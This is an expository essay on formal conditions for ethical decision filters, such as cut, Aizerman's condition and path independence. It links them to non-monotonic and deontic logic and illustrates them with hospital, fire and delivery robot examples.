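Idempotence allows some absurd filters. For example, a filter could permit only the best plan when the menu has an even number of plans, and only the worst when it has an odd number (assuming no ties). Given four plans, it permits the best. On the second pass, that plan is the only one on the menu, so it is also the worst, and the filter permits it again. But if the agent deletes one rejected plan from the original four, the filter switches to the worst of the remaining three.

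Idempotence does not cover this because it compares X with only one smaller menu, S(X). An agent running out of memory may delete only some of the rejected plans, which leaves a menu between S(X) and X.

### Cut implies idempotence

Cut covers all of these menus:

if S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then S(X) ⊆ S(Y).

As long as the agent deletes only rejected plans, every permissible plan stays permissible. Lindström gives a short proof that any filter with this property is idempotent. Choose Y = S(X), so that the agent deletes every rejected plan. The condition S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X holds, and cut gives

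S(X) ⊆ S(S(X)).

Since a second pass can never add a plan, the two sets are equal.

It follows that the average-score filter, which isn't idempotent, must also violate cut. If we delete only the plan that scores 1, the mean of the remaining scores 2, 3 and 6 is 11/3, and the plan that scores 3 is no longer permitted.

Counting filters gives a sense of how much stronger cut is than idempotence. Suppose there are three plans and a filter must return exactly one plan from every non-empty menu. The full menu has three possible results and each of the three pairs has two, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 such filters, all of them idempotent. Under cut, a filter that picks p from the full menu must also pick p from both pairs that contain it, so only the result for the remaining pair is open. That leaves 3 × 2 = 6 filters, each of which picks the highest plan in one of the six possible rankings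 of the three plans.

Limarga and colleagues report that all five of their filters are idempotent and satisfy cut. Hedonism compares each plan only with the present, so removing other plans doesn't affect the result. The other four filters permit a plan if it passes a comparison with every plan on the menu, so a permitted plan stays permitted when other plans are removed.

However, they explain the condition a little loosely, describing cut and Aizerman's condition together as the requirement that removing impermissible plans never makes a permissible one impermissible. Cut alone requires this, and Aizerman's condition adds that the removal never makes another plan permissible.

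### The guarded route

A filter can be idempotent and still violate cut in a way that matters for safety. Suppose a hospital robot has to take a radioactive sample to a laboratory by one of three routes:

- **Route a** is a shortcut through a waiting room, with the sample unshielded.
- **Route b** is a long service corridor.
- **Route c** is the same shortcut as a, but with the sample in a heavy lead case.

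Moving the case takes a lot of time and energy, so route a takes the least, b takes more, and c takes the most. The designer forbids a whenever c is available, reasoning that nobody should carry the sample unshielded past patients if they could have shielded it. The filter returns only the route that takes the least time and energy among those that are not forbidden.

| Menu | Forbidden | Result |
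|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | a | b |
| {a, b} | none | a |
| {a, c} | a | c |
| {b, c} | none | b |

From the full menu {a, b, c}, the robot chooses b, the corridor route. Since it isn't going to use c, its planner may delete c to save memory. But then nothing forbids a, which uses fewer resources than b, so the robot carries the unshielded sample through the waiting room. Cut fails because S({a, b, c}) = {b}, but b is no longer permitted after the agent deletes only a rejected plan.

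The filter is idempotent because it returns exactly one route from every menu. An engineer who tested it by running it twice would find nothing wrong, since the second pass would receive only b and return b. The test would miss the dangerous menu, from which the planner has deleted c but not a.

The problem arises because c is a route the robot could take, and its availability is also the reason for forbidding a. The filter rejects c because of its cost, but c is still available. If we apply only the moral rule to the full menu, it permits b and c and rejects a. Deleting a at that point would be harmless. So one solution is for the planner to delete only the plans that the moral rule rejects, and to keep those that are merely expensive until the robot has chosen.

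Another option is to store the lead case's availability as a fact about the world and forbid route a whenever the case is available. Deleting c from the menu doesn't change that fact, so a remains forbidden and the robot takes b from {a, b}. While a case is available, the revised filter picks the cheapest route other than a. It satisfies cut, because the cheapest route is still the cheapest after the agent deletes some of the others. It gives up non-emptiness, because it permits nothing if the planner submits only a, but that seems right when the robot could fetch the case.

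This resembles the repair of the average-score filter. Both filters used the menu as a record of what the agent could do, and that record became wrong once the agent started deleting plans. Not every violation of cut comes from this error, though, and some moral norms that depend on the alternatives may give good reasons to reject the condition.

### Where the name comes from

Cut gets its name from the logic of defeasible reasoning, where new information can overturn a conclusion, as in the earlier example of the Quaker who is also a Republican. Logicians had to decide which premises could be added without changing the conclusions. An obvious candidate is a statement the reasoner has already inferred.

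In 1985, Dov Gabbay proposed that any reasonable form of inference should obey a small set of rules, and one of them was cut:

if α follows from Γ, and β follows from Γ together with α, then β follows from Γ.

Here Γ is a set of premises, and α and β are statements. The rule lets the reasoner cut out the intermediate step α. For example, if we may infer from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, and from "Tweety is a bird that flies" that Tweety has strong chest muscles, then we may infer from "Tweety is a bird" alone that Tweety has strong chest muscles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that a reasoner therefore gains no inferential power by adding a conclusion to the premises. The entry lists cut among the properties that logicians commonly treat as central to the field.

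But some natural ways of reasoning violate cut. Suppose someone accepts a conclusion whenever it is at least 90 per cent probable. On an island with 100 birds, 90 can fly. Of those 90, 81 nest in trees, and none of the flightless birds do. A bird on this island is 90 per cent likely to be able to fly, so the reasoner accepts that it can. A bird there that can fly is 90 per cent likely to nest in a tree, so the reasoner then accepts that it does. But only 81 of the 100 birds nest in trees, so someone who knows only that an animal is one of these birds should not accept that it nests in a tree. The first conclusion had a 10 per cent risk of error, which the reasoner ignored when using it as a premise.

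Idempotence also has a counterpart in logic, where drawing conclusions from all of one's conclusions should yield nothing new. Lehmann, in *Nonmonotonic Logics and Semantics*, takes this to require that the strength of a conclusion not depend on the length of the chain of arguments behind it. He considers this uncontroversial for mathematical logicians, but concedes that most reasoners with limited resources may not achieve it.

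Lehmann also proves a result, which he credits to David Makinson, that idempotence is enough for cut if the reasoner never loses a conclusion by adding another conclusion to the premises. The corresponding requirement for filters is Aizerman's condition, which the guarded-route filter violates because deleting *c* makes *a* permissible.

### From conclusions to plans

Makinson generalised Gabbay's rule to arbitrary sets of premises. Write C(Γ) for the set of everything that follows from Γ, and let Δ be a set that contains all of Γ and possibly some of its conclusions as well. Cut then becomes

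if Γ ⊆ Δ ⊆ C(Γ), then C(Δ) ⊆ C(Γ).

This looks similar to the condition on filters, but the final inclusion seems to be reversed. The larger set of premises, Δ, corresponds to the smaller menu, Y, so we might expect S(Y) ⊆ S(X), but cut for filters requires S(X) ⊆ S(Y).

Lindström proves that the two conditions match in his setting, where a conclusion is whatever holds in all the states that S selects. The argument goes as follows:

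1. Let X be the set of states in which every statement in Γ holds, and Y the set in which every statement in Δ holds. Since Δ includes all the premises in Γ, any state in Y is also in X. So Y ⊆ X.
2. Every statement in Δ follows from Γ, which means that it holds in all the states in S(X). So S(X) ⊆ Y.
3. Together these give S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, the situation that cut for filters describes.
4. If S(X) ⊆ S(Y), then any statement that holds throughout S(Y) also holds throughout S(X). So everything that follows from Δ already follows from Γ, as the logical rule requires.
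5. Now suppose that S(Y) leaves out some state s from S(X). The statement "the actual state is one of those in S(Y)" holds throughout S(Y) but is false in s. It follows from Δ but not from Γ, which violates the logical rule.

The last step assumes that some collection of statements in the language describes S(Y) exactly. Lindström guarantees this by using a model in which S selects only sets that can be described this way.

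The inclusion reverses because the states in a smaller set have more in common. If the selected states are a warm sunny day and a cold sunny day, the reasoner can conclude only that it is sunny. If the cold day is removed, the reasoner can also conclude that it is warm. Losing a selected state therefore creates new conclusions, so a rule against new conclusions becomes a rule against losing selected states. When we replace states with plans, the rule forbids losing permissible plans.

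The guarded route shows how this failure affects reasoning about the robot. Suppose we know that the robot can take a, b or c, and that it follows the filter. We conclude that it will take b, and therefore that it won't take c. If we add "it won't take c" to our premises and apply the filter again, only a and b remain, and we conclude that it will take a. This contradicts our first conclusion, even though the only premise we added was one we had already derived.

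### Cut as a rule about obligations

We can also read cut as a rule about what an agent is required to do. Say that B is *required given A* if, when the menu contains only the plans that satisfy A, every permissible plan satisfies B. This is close to the definition of obligation that Parent and Benzmüller use, with permissible plans in place of the best worlds. Cut then supports the following rule:

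if B is required given A, and C is required given A and B, then C is required given A.

To prove it, let X be the set of plans that satisfy A, and let Y be the set of plans that satisfy both A and B. Since B is required given A, every plan in S(X) satisfies B, so S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X. By cut, S(X) ⊆ S(Y). Since C is required given A and B, every plan in S(Y) satisfies C, so every plan in S(X) does too.

Suppose that the fire robot can also go to the assembly point outside and count the employees, to make sure nobody is missing. Its designer scores four plans:

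| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| evacuate the employees, then count them | 3 |
| evacuate the employees without counting them | 2 |
| stay inside and fight the fire | 1 |
| go to the assembly point without evacuating anyone | 0 |

Let the filter be Utilitarianism, and let A be the fact that there is a fire, which all four plans satisfy. Only the first plan is permissible, so evacuating is required. If we restrict the menu to the two plans that evacuate, the first is still the only permissible one, so going to the assembly point is required given evacuation. By the rule, going to the assembly point is then required given the fire, and the first plan does include it.

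The guarded-route filter breaks this rule. It requires the robot to avoid c and, given that the robot avoids c, it requires the robot to take a. By the rule, the filter should require a outright, but it permits only b.

Any filter that permits the optimal or the maximal plans of a fixed ranking obeys the rule, because such plans stay optimal or maximal when the agent deletes others. In the logic that Parent and Benzmüller call system E, which assumes nothing about the ranking's properties, the rule follows from two axioms. The first lets us infer "given A, it is required that C holds if B does" from "C is required given A and B". The second combines this result with "B is required given A" to yield "C is required given A". Parent and Benzmüller verified by computer that both axioms hold for any ranking.

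Cut differs from *transitivity*, which is the rule that if B is required given A, and C is required given B, then C is required given A. Transitivity drops A from the second premise, and it fails even for sensible rankings. Suppose that if the robot doesn't evacuate first, it ought at least to put out the fire at some stage, and that if it puts out the fire at some stage, it ought to evacuate first. By transitivity, if it doesn't evacuate first, it ought to evacuate first, which is absurd. Cut avoids this result because it would need the false premise that a robot that puts out the fire *without* evacuating first ought to evacuate first.

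### An objection to chaining obligations

Some deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation and permission, also reject the rule. They usually discuss a simpler version, *deontic detachment*, which says that if A ought to hold, and B ought to hold given A, then B ought to hold. This is the special case of the rule above in which the first condition is true of every plan. Both deontic detachment and transitivity fail, for example, in the logic in *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014).

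Parent and van der Torre, in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, discuss a counterexample by John Broome. Its premises are that you ought to exercise hard and that, if you exercise hard, you ought to eat heartily. It follows by deontic detachment that you ought to eat heartily. Broome responds, "What, if you do not take exercise?" The obligation to eat heartily seems to depend on your fulfilling the obligation to exercise, and the conclusion omits this condition.

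The fire robot can have the same problem. We concluded that it is required to go to the assembly point. But if it doesn't evacuate anyone, going there is the worst thing it can do, because there will be nobody to count and it could have been fighting the fire.

In reply, Parent and van der Torre infer from the same premises only that you ought to exercise *and* eat heartily. They call this *aggregative* detachment. It keeps the two obligations together, so it does not imply that someone who hasn't exercised ought to eat heartily. *Cumulative Aggregation* describes a version of cut that works in the same way and is also meant to block such counterexamples.

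But this reply requires Parent and van der Torre to give up *weakening*, which most deontic logics accept. Weakening is the principle that if something ought to hold, then so should whatever follows from it. "You exercise and eat heartily" implies "you eat heartily", so weakening would bring back the original conclusion.

A designer who derives requirements from a filter can't avoid weakening under the definition above, which makes a requirement something all permissible plans have in common. If every permissible plan includes both evacuating and counting, then every permissible plan includes counting, so counting is also a requirement.

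A better answer for filters is that the conclusion is true but easy to misuse. "Going to the assembly point is required" means that every permissible plan includes it, and the only permissible plan also evacuates the employees. It doesn't mean that going there is a good idea whatever else the robot does. To find out what the robot should do if it doesn't evacuate the employees, we apply the filter to the menu of plans that don't evacuate them, and it permits only fighting the fire. The same scores produce both verdicts, and cut holds throughout.

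Deontic logicians make a related distinction between ideal and actual duties. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) contrasts deontic detachment with *factual detachment*, which says that if B ought to hold given A, and A is in fact the case, then B ought to hold. It reports the view of José Carmo and Andrew Jones that deontic detachment yields ideal duties and factual detachment yields actual ones. Allowing both without restriction leads to trouble in a famous puzzle by Roderick Chisholm, which has the same structure as our example:

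1. The robot ought to evacuate the employees.
2. If it evacuates them, it ought to go to the assembly point.
3. If it doesn't evacuate them, it ought not to go to the assembly point.
4. It doesn't evacuate them.

Deontic detachment applied to the first two statements implies that the robot ought to go to the assembly point, but factual detachment applied to the last two implies that it ought not to. A filter avoids this contradiction because the first verdict concerns the menu of all four plans and the second concerns only the plans without evacuation.

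The objection does reveal a risk in how a designer might use the filter. Suppose the robot's software extracts separate duties from the permissible plans, such as "evacuate" and "go to the assembly point", and assigns them to different modules. If the evacuation fails because a door is jammed, the second module will still send the robot outside. The robot should instead carry out a permissible plan as a whole and, if part of it becomes impossible, apply the filter again to the plans that remain.

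## Aizerman's condition and filtering in batches

Cut protects the plans that a filter permits, but it lets a rejected plan gain permission when the agent deletes other rejected plans. *Aizerman's condition*, named after the Soviet control theorist Mark Aizerman, rules this out:

if S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then S(Y) ⊆ S(X).

As before, Y is the menu X without some of its rejected plans.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a town by three routes:

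| Route | Time | Danger to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, along the canal | 36 minutes | low |
| *b*, along the high street | 28 minutes | medium |
| *c*, past a school gate | 20 minutes | high |

The designer thinks the robot should accept a short delay for the sake of safety, but not a long one. One route therefore *beats* another if it is safer and takes at most ten minutes longer, and the filter forbids any route that is beaten. Route a beats b and takes eight minutes longer than b. Route b beats c and takes eight minutes longer than c. But a does not beat c, because it takes sixteen minutes longer.

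On the menu {a, b, c}, the filter permits only a. If the planner deletes b, which the filter has rejected, nothing left on the menu beats c, so S({a, c}) = {a, c}. The robot may now drive past the school, although the high street is still open and would take only eight minutes more. This breaks Aizerman's condition. The filter does satisfy cut, since deleting routes cannot add one that beats a permitted route.

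By contrast, the average-score filter meets Aizerman's condition but breaks cut, as the menu with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 showed, so neither condition implies the other. It meets Aizerman's condition because rejected plans score below the mean. Deleting them never lowers the mean, so a plan that fell below the old mean also falls below the new one.

Aizerman's condition is especially demanding in a dilemma. If S(X) is empty, every smaller menu Y lies between S(X) and X, so the filter must reject everything on Y too. A filter therefore fails the condition if it sometimes permits nothing but approves any plan submitted alone, as the three harm filters do.

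### The outcast condition

Cut and Aizerman's condition together make up the *outcast condition*:

if S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then S(Y) = S(X).

An agent whose filter meets it can delete rejected plans at any time without changing the result.

A filter that meets Aizerman's condition needs only idempotence to meet the outcast condition. This is the direct counterpart of Makinson's result about idempotence and cut in logic. *Choice Functions*, a collection of machine-checked proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, includes this counterpart and credits it to Moulin. Suppose S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X. Aizerman's condition gives S(Y) ⊆ S(X), so S(Y) ⊆ S(X) ⊆ Y. Applying the condition again, with Y as the larger menu and S(X) as the smaller, gives S(S(X)) ⊆ S(Y). By idempotence, S(S(X)) = S(X), so S(X) ⊆ S(Y), as cut requires. So if a filter meets Aizerman's condition, running it twice is a good test for cut.

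The outcast condition has many names. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) writes it as α̂ and traces it to Chernoff, who called it postulate 5\* in 1954. Other choice theorists call it the strong superset property. In matching theory, which studies how to assign students to schools or workers to firms, *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) calls it the irrelevance of rejected elements. Others in that field call it the irrelevance of rejected contracts, or simply "consistency", which is confusing because consistency preservation is another name for non-emptiness. The condition is easy to overlook. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs, Aygün and Sönmez proposed adding it to repair matching results that Hatfield and Milgrom had published in 2005.

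Chernoff did not require the condition of rational choice, and Brandt and Harrenstein think that later theorists have neglected it. Their case for it rests on a theorem about preferences between sets. Choice theorists usually explain a choice by a preference between single options, so that S(X) contains the options in X that no other option beats. Brandt and Harrenstein instead compare non-empty sets of options, and S(X) is the one subset of X that no other subset beats. They prove that some relation between sets explains a filter in this way if and only if the filter meets the outcast condition. (They assume that the filter always permits something.)

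For one direction of the proof, suppose such a relation exists and the agent deletes only rejected plans from X, leaving Y. Then S(X) is still a subset of Y. Every subset of Y is also a subset of X, so none of them beats S(X), and the filter must return S(X) again.

For the other half, suppose the filter meets the outcast condition. Say that a set A beats a different set B if the filter returns A from A ∪ B. Two sets cannot beat each other, because the filter returns only one set from their union. Take any non-empty B ⊆ X other than S(X). Since S(X) ⊆ S(X) ∪ B ⊆ X, the outcast condition implies that the filter returns S(X) from S(X) ∪ B. So S(X) beats every other non-empty subset of X.

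Brandt and Harrenstein illustrate the result with a voting example, which works equally well with moral theories as the voters. Suppose three theories rank the plans p, q and r in these orders, from best to worst:

- p, q, r
- q, r, p
- r, p, q

Two of the three theories prefer p to q, two prefer q to r, and two prefer r to p. A filter permits the majority's choice from each pair, and permits all three plans when all three are available. No ranking of the plans explains this, because p is permissible when q and r are available but not when r is the only alternative. A relation between sets explains it, with {p, q, r} beating every other set, {p} beating {q}, {q} beating {r}, and {r} beating {p}.

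Brandt and Harrenstein suggest that their theorem can serve as a strong argument for the outcast condition. The argument seems weaker for an ethical filter. The proof constructs the relation from the filter's own verdicts, and the relation may be cyclic, so its existence gives us no independent reason to think the verdicts are right. The better argument is the practical one that, without the condition, what the robot may do depends on which rejected plans it still has in memory.

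### Path independence

An agent can also save work by dividing its plans into batches, filtering each batch, and then filtering the survivors together. *Path independence* requires this to give the same result as filtering all the plans at once:

S(S(X) ∪ S(Y)) = S(X ∪ Y).

The economist Charles Plott introduced path independence in 1973, in work on collective decisions. Economists commonly required a group's choices to follow from a single ranking of the options, but Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting rule can guarantee this while meeting a few other modest requirements, such as not letting one voter decide everything. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* describes path independence as Plott's way of weakening the demand for rationality. Arrow had valued a ranking partly because it makes the final choice independent of the path by which a group reaches it, and Plott required that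 independence without requiring a ranking. This had limited success as a way around Arrow's theorem, because path independence implies Chernoff's condition, and Brandt and Harrenstein note that even much weaker versions of Chernoff's condition lead to similar impossibility results. But the practical reason for wanting path independence applies to any agent that cannot examine all its options together.

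The delivery robot's filter is not path independent. Suppose one processor finds routes a and b while another finds only c. The first returns a, because a beats b, and the second returns c. The final round compares a with c and permits both, whereas filtering all three at once permits only a. If the second processor had found b as well as c, it would have rejected c. Whether the robot may drive past the school therefore depends on which processor finds the high street. Repeating the final round does not remove c, because the filter permits both a and c every time.

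The outcast condition is not enough to prevent such accidents. The filter based on three moral theories meets it, but if p and q form one batch and r another, the filter selects p from the first batch and then r over p in the final round. If p is alone in its batch, the filter ends with p, and if q is alone, it ends with q. Filtering all the plans at once would have permitted all three.

### Why batches need two conditions

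Lindström states that on a full domain (where the filter gives a verdict on every set of plans), path independence is equivalent to Chernoff's condition and Aizerman's condition together. Under Chernoff's condition, a permissible plan stays permissible in every smaller menu that contains it. A plan that is permissible on the whole menu is therefore also permissible in its batch and in the final round, so filtering in batches doesn't lose it.

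Aizerman's condition ensures that filtering in batches doesn't let extra plans through. Before the final round, the agent drops only plans that the filter would have rejected from the whole menu. Chernoff's condition implies cut, so a filter that meets both Chernoff's and Aizerman's conditions meets the outcast condition, and dropping those plans doesn't change which plans pass the final round.

To prove the converse, start with a path-independent filter. Everything that it permits on X ∪ Y must have survived one of the batches, so

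S(X ∪ Y) ⊆ S(X) ∪ S(Y).

Suppose that p is permissible on X and belongs to a smaller menu Y. If we split X into two batches, Y and the remaining plans, p must survive the filtering of Y, so it is permissible on Y, as Chernoff's condition requires. This step needs the full domain because the filter must also be defined on the remaining plans.

For Aizerman's condition, first take both batches to be X. Path independence then says that S(S(X)) = S(X), so the filter is idempotent. It follows that

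S(S(X) ∪ Y) = S(S(S(X)) ∪ S(Y)) = S(S(X) ∪ S(Y)) = S(X ∪ Y).

If S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, the left side is S(Y) and the right side is S(X), so S(Y) = S(X). *Stable sets of contracts in two-sided markets* (2021) derives both conditions in much the same way. Alva and Doğan prove the equivalence without assuming that the filter always permits something, so their proof also covers filters that produce dilemmas.

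A filter that meets Chernoff's condition but not Aizerman's can therefore err only by permitting too much. For an ethical filter, this is usually more dangerous than permitting too little. For example, Harm Avoidance returns nothing from a batch that contains [evacuate] and [extinguish], so if [call] is in a batch of its own, it enters the final round alone and passes.

### Planning in parallel

Path independence extends to any number of batches, because the agent can combine them two at a time. A filter that compares every pair among a million plans makes about 500 billion comparisons. If a thousand processors each filter a thousand plans and return one, the total is about 500 million, including the final round among the returned plans. Each processor can delete the plans it rejects. The result doesn't depend on how the agent distributes the work, which makes it easier for an investigator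 to reproduce the decision.

The same property lets a planner that finds plans over time keep only a shortlist. Whenever it finds new plans, it filters them together with the shortlist. Because S(S(X) ∪ Y) = S(X ∪ Y), the result is the same as if it had kept every plan and filtered them all at once.

Some places already run school admissions this way, using a procedure called *deferred acceptance*. In each round, a school chooses from its new applicants and those it kept from the previous round. Rejected students then apply elsewhere. Alva and Doğan explain that rejections must be final for the procedure to work, and that path independence is crucial for reaching a stable assignment, in which no student prefers another school that would take them.

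However, acceptances are provisional until the last round, and so are an ethical filter's permissions. The fire robot should not carry out a plan that starts with *call* just because that plan was the best in the first batch.

Path independence also matters for an agent that picks at random among its permissible plans. With only a and c on the menu, the delivery robot might take each route half the time. If we add b, it always takes a, so adding a route it never uses has doubled the chance of a. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies a standard way of choosing at random among the selected options, and proves that without path independence, adding an option sometimes makes another one more likely.

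A designer whose filter lacks path independence can still use batches, but they will save less work. For the delivery robot, each processor could report the routes it rejects as well as those it permits. The final round would remove any surviving route that a reported route beats, so b would still rule out c. Alternatively, the designer could let a beat c because a beats b and b beats c. That restores Aizerman's condition but changes the moral rule. With enough routes in between, a chain of ten-minute delays could oblige the robot to take a detour of several hours even when the intermediate routes are closed.

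### Permitting the top plan of several rankings

Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski found a simple description of the filters that are path independent. Suppose there are finitely many plans and the filter always permits at least one. Then it is path independent if and only if there are rankings without ties, R₁ to Rₖ, such that

S(X) = {the top plan of X in R₁, …, the top plan of X in Rₖ}.

The rankings stay the same for every menu, and several may have the same top plan. Moulin calls such filters *pseudo-rationalizable*. The result had circulated in Russian before his 1985 summary made it readily available in the West.

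Every filter of this form is path independent. The top plan of X ∪ Y in a given ranking is also the top plan of its own batch, so it reaches the final round and ranks first there too.

The other direction is more surprising. Lahiri (1999), in *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting*, gives a proof by induction that is simpler than the original. There is also a direct way to construct the rankings:

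1. Start with the set of all plans. Take out one that the filter permits and rank it first. Take out one that the filter permits from the remaining plans, rank it second, and continue until no plans are left.
2. The top plan of any menu X in this ranking is permissible on X. When we took it out, all of X was still present, and the filter permitted it. By Chernoff's condition, it is also permissible on the smaller menu X.
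3. Now choose any menu X and any plan p in S(X). We can build a ranking in which p is the top plan of X. As long as the filter permits some remaining plan outside X, take out that plan. Eventually the filter permits only plans in X. If W is the set of remaining plans at that point, then S(W) ⊆ X ⊆ W, so the outcast condition gives S(W) = S(X). This set contains p, so we can take out p next.
4. Collect one such ranking for each menu and each plan permissible on it. By step 3, every permissible plan is at the top of some ranking, and by step 2, no other plan is.

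The maximal-plans filter from the discussion of dilemmas illustrates these rankings. It permitted *evacuate* and *extinguish* but rejected *break in and extinguish* unless *extinguish* was unavailable. Two rankings produce these verdicts. One puts people first and orders the plans, from best to worst, *evacuate*, *extinguish*, *break in and extinguish*. The other puts the building first and orders them *extinguish*, *break in and extinguish*, *evacuate*. A plan is permissible if it is the best available plan on at least one ranking.

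The rankings don't always have such a natural meaning. *Sequential choice functions and stability problems* (2024) notes that selecting a fixed number of the best options is path independent. (Selecting the best half isn't, since it isn't idempotent.) Suppose a designer ranks three plans p, q, r, in that order, and permits the best two. The rankings p, r, q and q, r, p give the same results on every menu, but both put r above a plan that the designer considers better.

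For a designer who wants to combine several moral theories, the theorem suggests permitting whatever at least one theory ranks first. A points system would not be path independent. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that no *scoring rule*, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking and selects the highest total, meets the outcast condition. To adapt their example, suppose six ethicists rank three plans:

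| Ethicists | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | p | r | q |
| two | q | p | r |
| one | r | q | p |

With two points for first place and one for second, p gets 8 points and q and r get 5 each, so the filter permits only p. Three ethicists prefer p to q and three prefer q to p, so if the agent deletes r, the two plans tie and q becomes permissible.

Permitting every ethicist's first choice avoids this problem but lets all three plans through. Brandt and Harrenstein mention this rule as an exception to the failures they describe, but call it rather unattractive. It would be unattractive in an election, since it often fails to narrow the choice. It is more plausible as a standard of permissibility, where the aim may be to exclude only plans that no reasonable theory recommends.

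Each theory need not produce a single top plan. *Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) points out that if several filters are path independent, so is the filter that permits any plan at least one of them permits. A filter that permits only the plans they all permit may not be path independent. If one theory permits only p from {p, q} and the other permits only q, this filter permits nothing from {p, q}, yet it permits p when p is the only plan submitted.

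The permissive rule also has moral drawbacks. It gives an eccentric theory the same power to permit a plan as a widely accepted one. It can also exclude a good compromise. A plan that every theory ranks a close second is impermissible as long as all their first choices are available, even if each first choice is disastrous according to the other theories.

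## Chernoff, Sen and Arrow: when a ranking lies behind the filter

A filter that permits the top-ranked plan under each theory relies on several rankings. A designer may prefer a filter that permits whatever comes top in a single ranking, because one ranking is easier to state and check. Choice theorists have used three conditions to work out when a filter's verdicts could come from a single ranking, even one that nobody wrote down.

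**Chernoff's condition** requires a permissible plan to stay permissible in every smaller menu that contains it:

if Y ⊆ X, then S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(Y).

Equivalently, a rejected plan stays rejected when other plans are added to the menu ("increased competition" in the Archive of Formal Proofs).

**Sen's condition** applies when some plan is permissible on both of two menus. Every plan that is permissible on their overlap must then be permissible on both menus too:

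if S(X) ∩ S(Y) ≠ ∅, then S(X ∩ Y) ⊆ S(X) ∩ S(Y).

**Arrow's condition** applies when a smaller menu keeps at least one permissible plan. The filter must then permit exactly the permissible plans that are still available:

if Y ⊆ X and S(X) ∩ Y ≠ ∅, then S(Y) = S(X) ∩ Y.

Three small filters show how the conditions differ. Each of them permits any plan that is alone on the menu.

| Filter | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} |
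|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | a, b | a, b | a | b |
| Switch | a, b | a, b | c | b |
| Gap | a, b | a, b | a, c | b |

Tie is Utilitarianism where a and b score 2 and c scores 1. Gap is the maximal-plans filter applied to the fire case, where a is *evacuate*, b is *extinguish* and c is *break in and extinguish*. Switch is a list of verdicts with no rationale. The filters disagree only about {a, c}, the menu left when b is removed.

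Tie meets all three conditions. Switch breaks Chernoff's condition, because a is permissible on the full menu but not on {a, c}. It meets Sen's condition, because {a, c} and the full menu have no permissible plan in common. Gap, as the discussion of dilemmas showed, meets Chernoff's condition but breaks Sen's. Switch and Gap both break Arrow's condition. If a filter permits a and b on the full menu, Arrow's condition requires it to permit only a on {a, c}.

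### Chernoff's condition and cut

Chernoff's condition implies cut. If S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then all the plans in S(X) are still in Y, so

S(X) = S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(Y).

The converse fails, as Switch shows. On the full menu, Switch rejects only c, and deleting c leaves a and b permissible. On {a, c} and {b, c}, Switch rejects one plan, and the other remains permissible when the rejected plan is deleted. So Switch meets cut but breaks Chernoff's condition.

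The difference matters when a robot can no longer carry out a permissible plan. Cut guarantees that the other permissible plans stay permissible only when the plans removed were rejected ones. Suppose a jammed door blocks plan b for a robot with the Switch filter. Plan a was permissible before the door jammed and its consequences haven't changed, but the filter now rejects it and permits c. Chernoff's condition rules out this change.

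### Two wordings of Sen's condition

Lindström also states Sen's condition for menus where one contains the other:

if X ⊆ Y and S(X) ∩ S(Y) ≠ ∅, then S(X) ⊆ S(Y).

Under Amartya Sen's property β, if two plans are both permissible on a menu, then on any larger menu that includes it, either both are permissible or neither is.

The two wordings are guaranteed to be equivalent only for filters that meet Chernoff's condition, though Lindström presents them as interchangeable. The overlap wording always implies the nested one, because the overlap of X with a larger menu is X itself. For the other direction, suppose p is permissible on both X and Y. By Chernoff's condition, p is also permissible on X ∩ Y. The nested wording then applies to X ∩ Y paired with either X or Y, so S(X ∩ Y) ⊆ S(X) and S(X ∩ Y) ⊆ S(Y).

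Without Chernoff's condition, this argument fails. One counterexample is a filter on four plans, a, b, c and d, that permits exactly one plan on every non-empty menu. It permits a on {a, b, c} and on {a, b, d}, but b on {a, b}. This filter meets the nested wording, since any two results that share a plan are identical. But it breaks the overlap wording, because the two larger menus share the permissible plan a, while on their overlap the filter permits b, which it rejects on both larger menus.

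Limarga and colleagues use the overlap wording, but their explanation is stricter than their formula. They write that if some plan is permissible on both menus, no other plan should be permissible on the overlap. The formula allows other plans if they are also permissible on both menus. For example, Tie permits a and b on both {a, b, c} and {a, b}. This satisfies the formula, but under the explanation only one of them could be permissible on {a, b}.

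They add that when a new plan joins a menu, the permissible plans should come only from the newcomer and the plans that were permissible before. In symbols, that is

S(X ∪ {p}) ⊆ S(X) ∪ {p},

which is Chernoff's condition for menus that differ by one plan. On finite menus, repeating the step gives the whole condition. Sen's condition doesn't imply it. When b joins {a, c}, Switch starts to permit a, which is neither the newcomer nor a plan that was permissible before, and yet Switch meets Sen's condition.

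### How the conditions imply one another

Lindström collects the main implications in a lemma, which uses two further conditions. *Distributivity* requires every plan that is permissible on a combined menu to be permissible on at least one of the parts:

S(X ∪ Y) ⊆ S(X) ∪ S(Y).

*Expansion* requires a plan that is permissible on each of two menus to be permissible on the combined menu:

S(X) ∩ S(Y) ⊆ S(X ∪ Y).

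Lindström states expansion for any number of menus, including infinitely many, and calls it Gamma. The two-menu version is enough for finitely many menus, because we can combine the menus one at a time.

| Implication | Proof |
|---|---|
| Cut implies idempotence | Take Y = S(X) in cut. |
| Chernoff implies cut | If S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then S(X) = S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(Y). |
| Chernoff implies distributivity | A plan in S(X ∪ Y) belongs to X or to Y, and it stays permissible there. |
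| Cut, Aizerman and distributivity imply path independence | By distributivity, S(X ∪ Y) ⊆ S(X) ∪ S(Y) ⊆ X ∪ Y. Cut and Aizerman then give S(S(X) ∪ S(Y)) = S(X ∪ Y). |
| On a full domain, path independence is equivalent to Chernoff and Aizerman | The section on batches proves both directions. |
| Arrow implies Chernoff | If S(X) ∩ Y is empty, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise it equals S(Y). |
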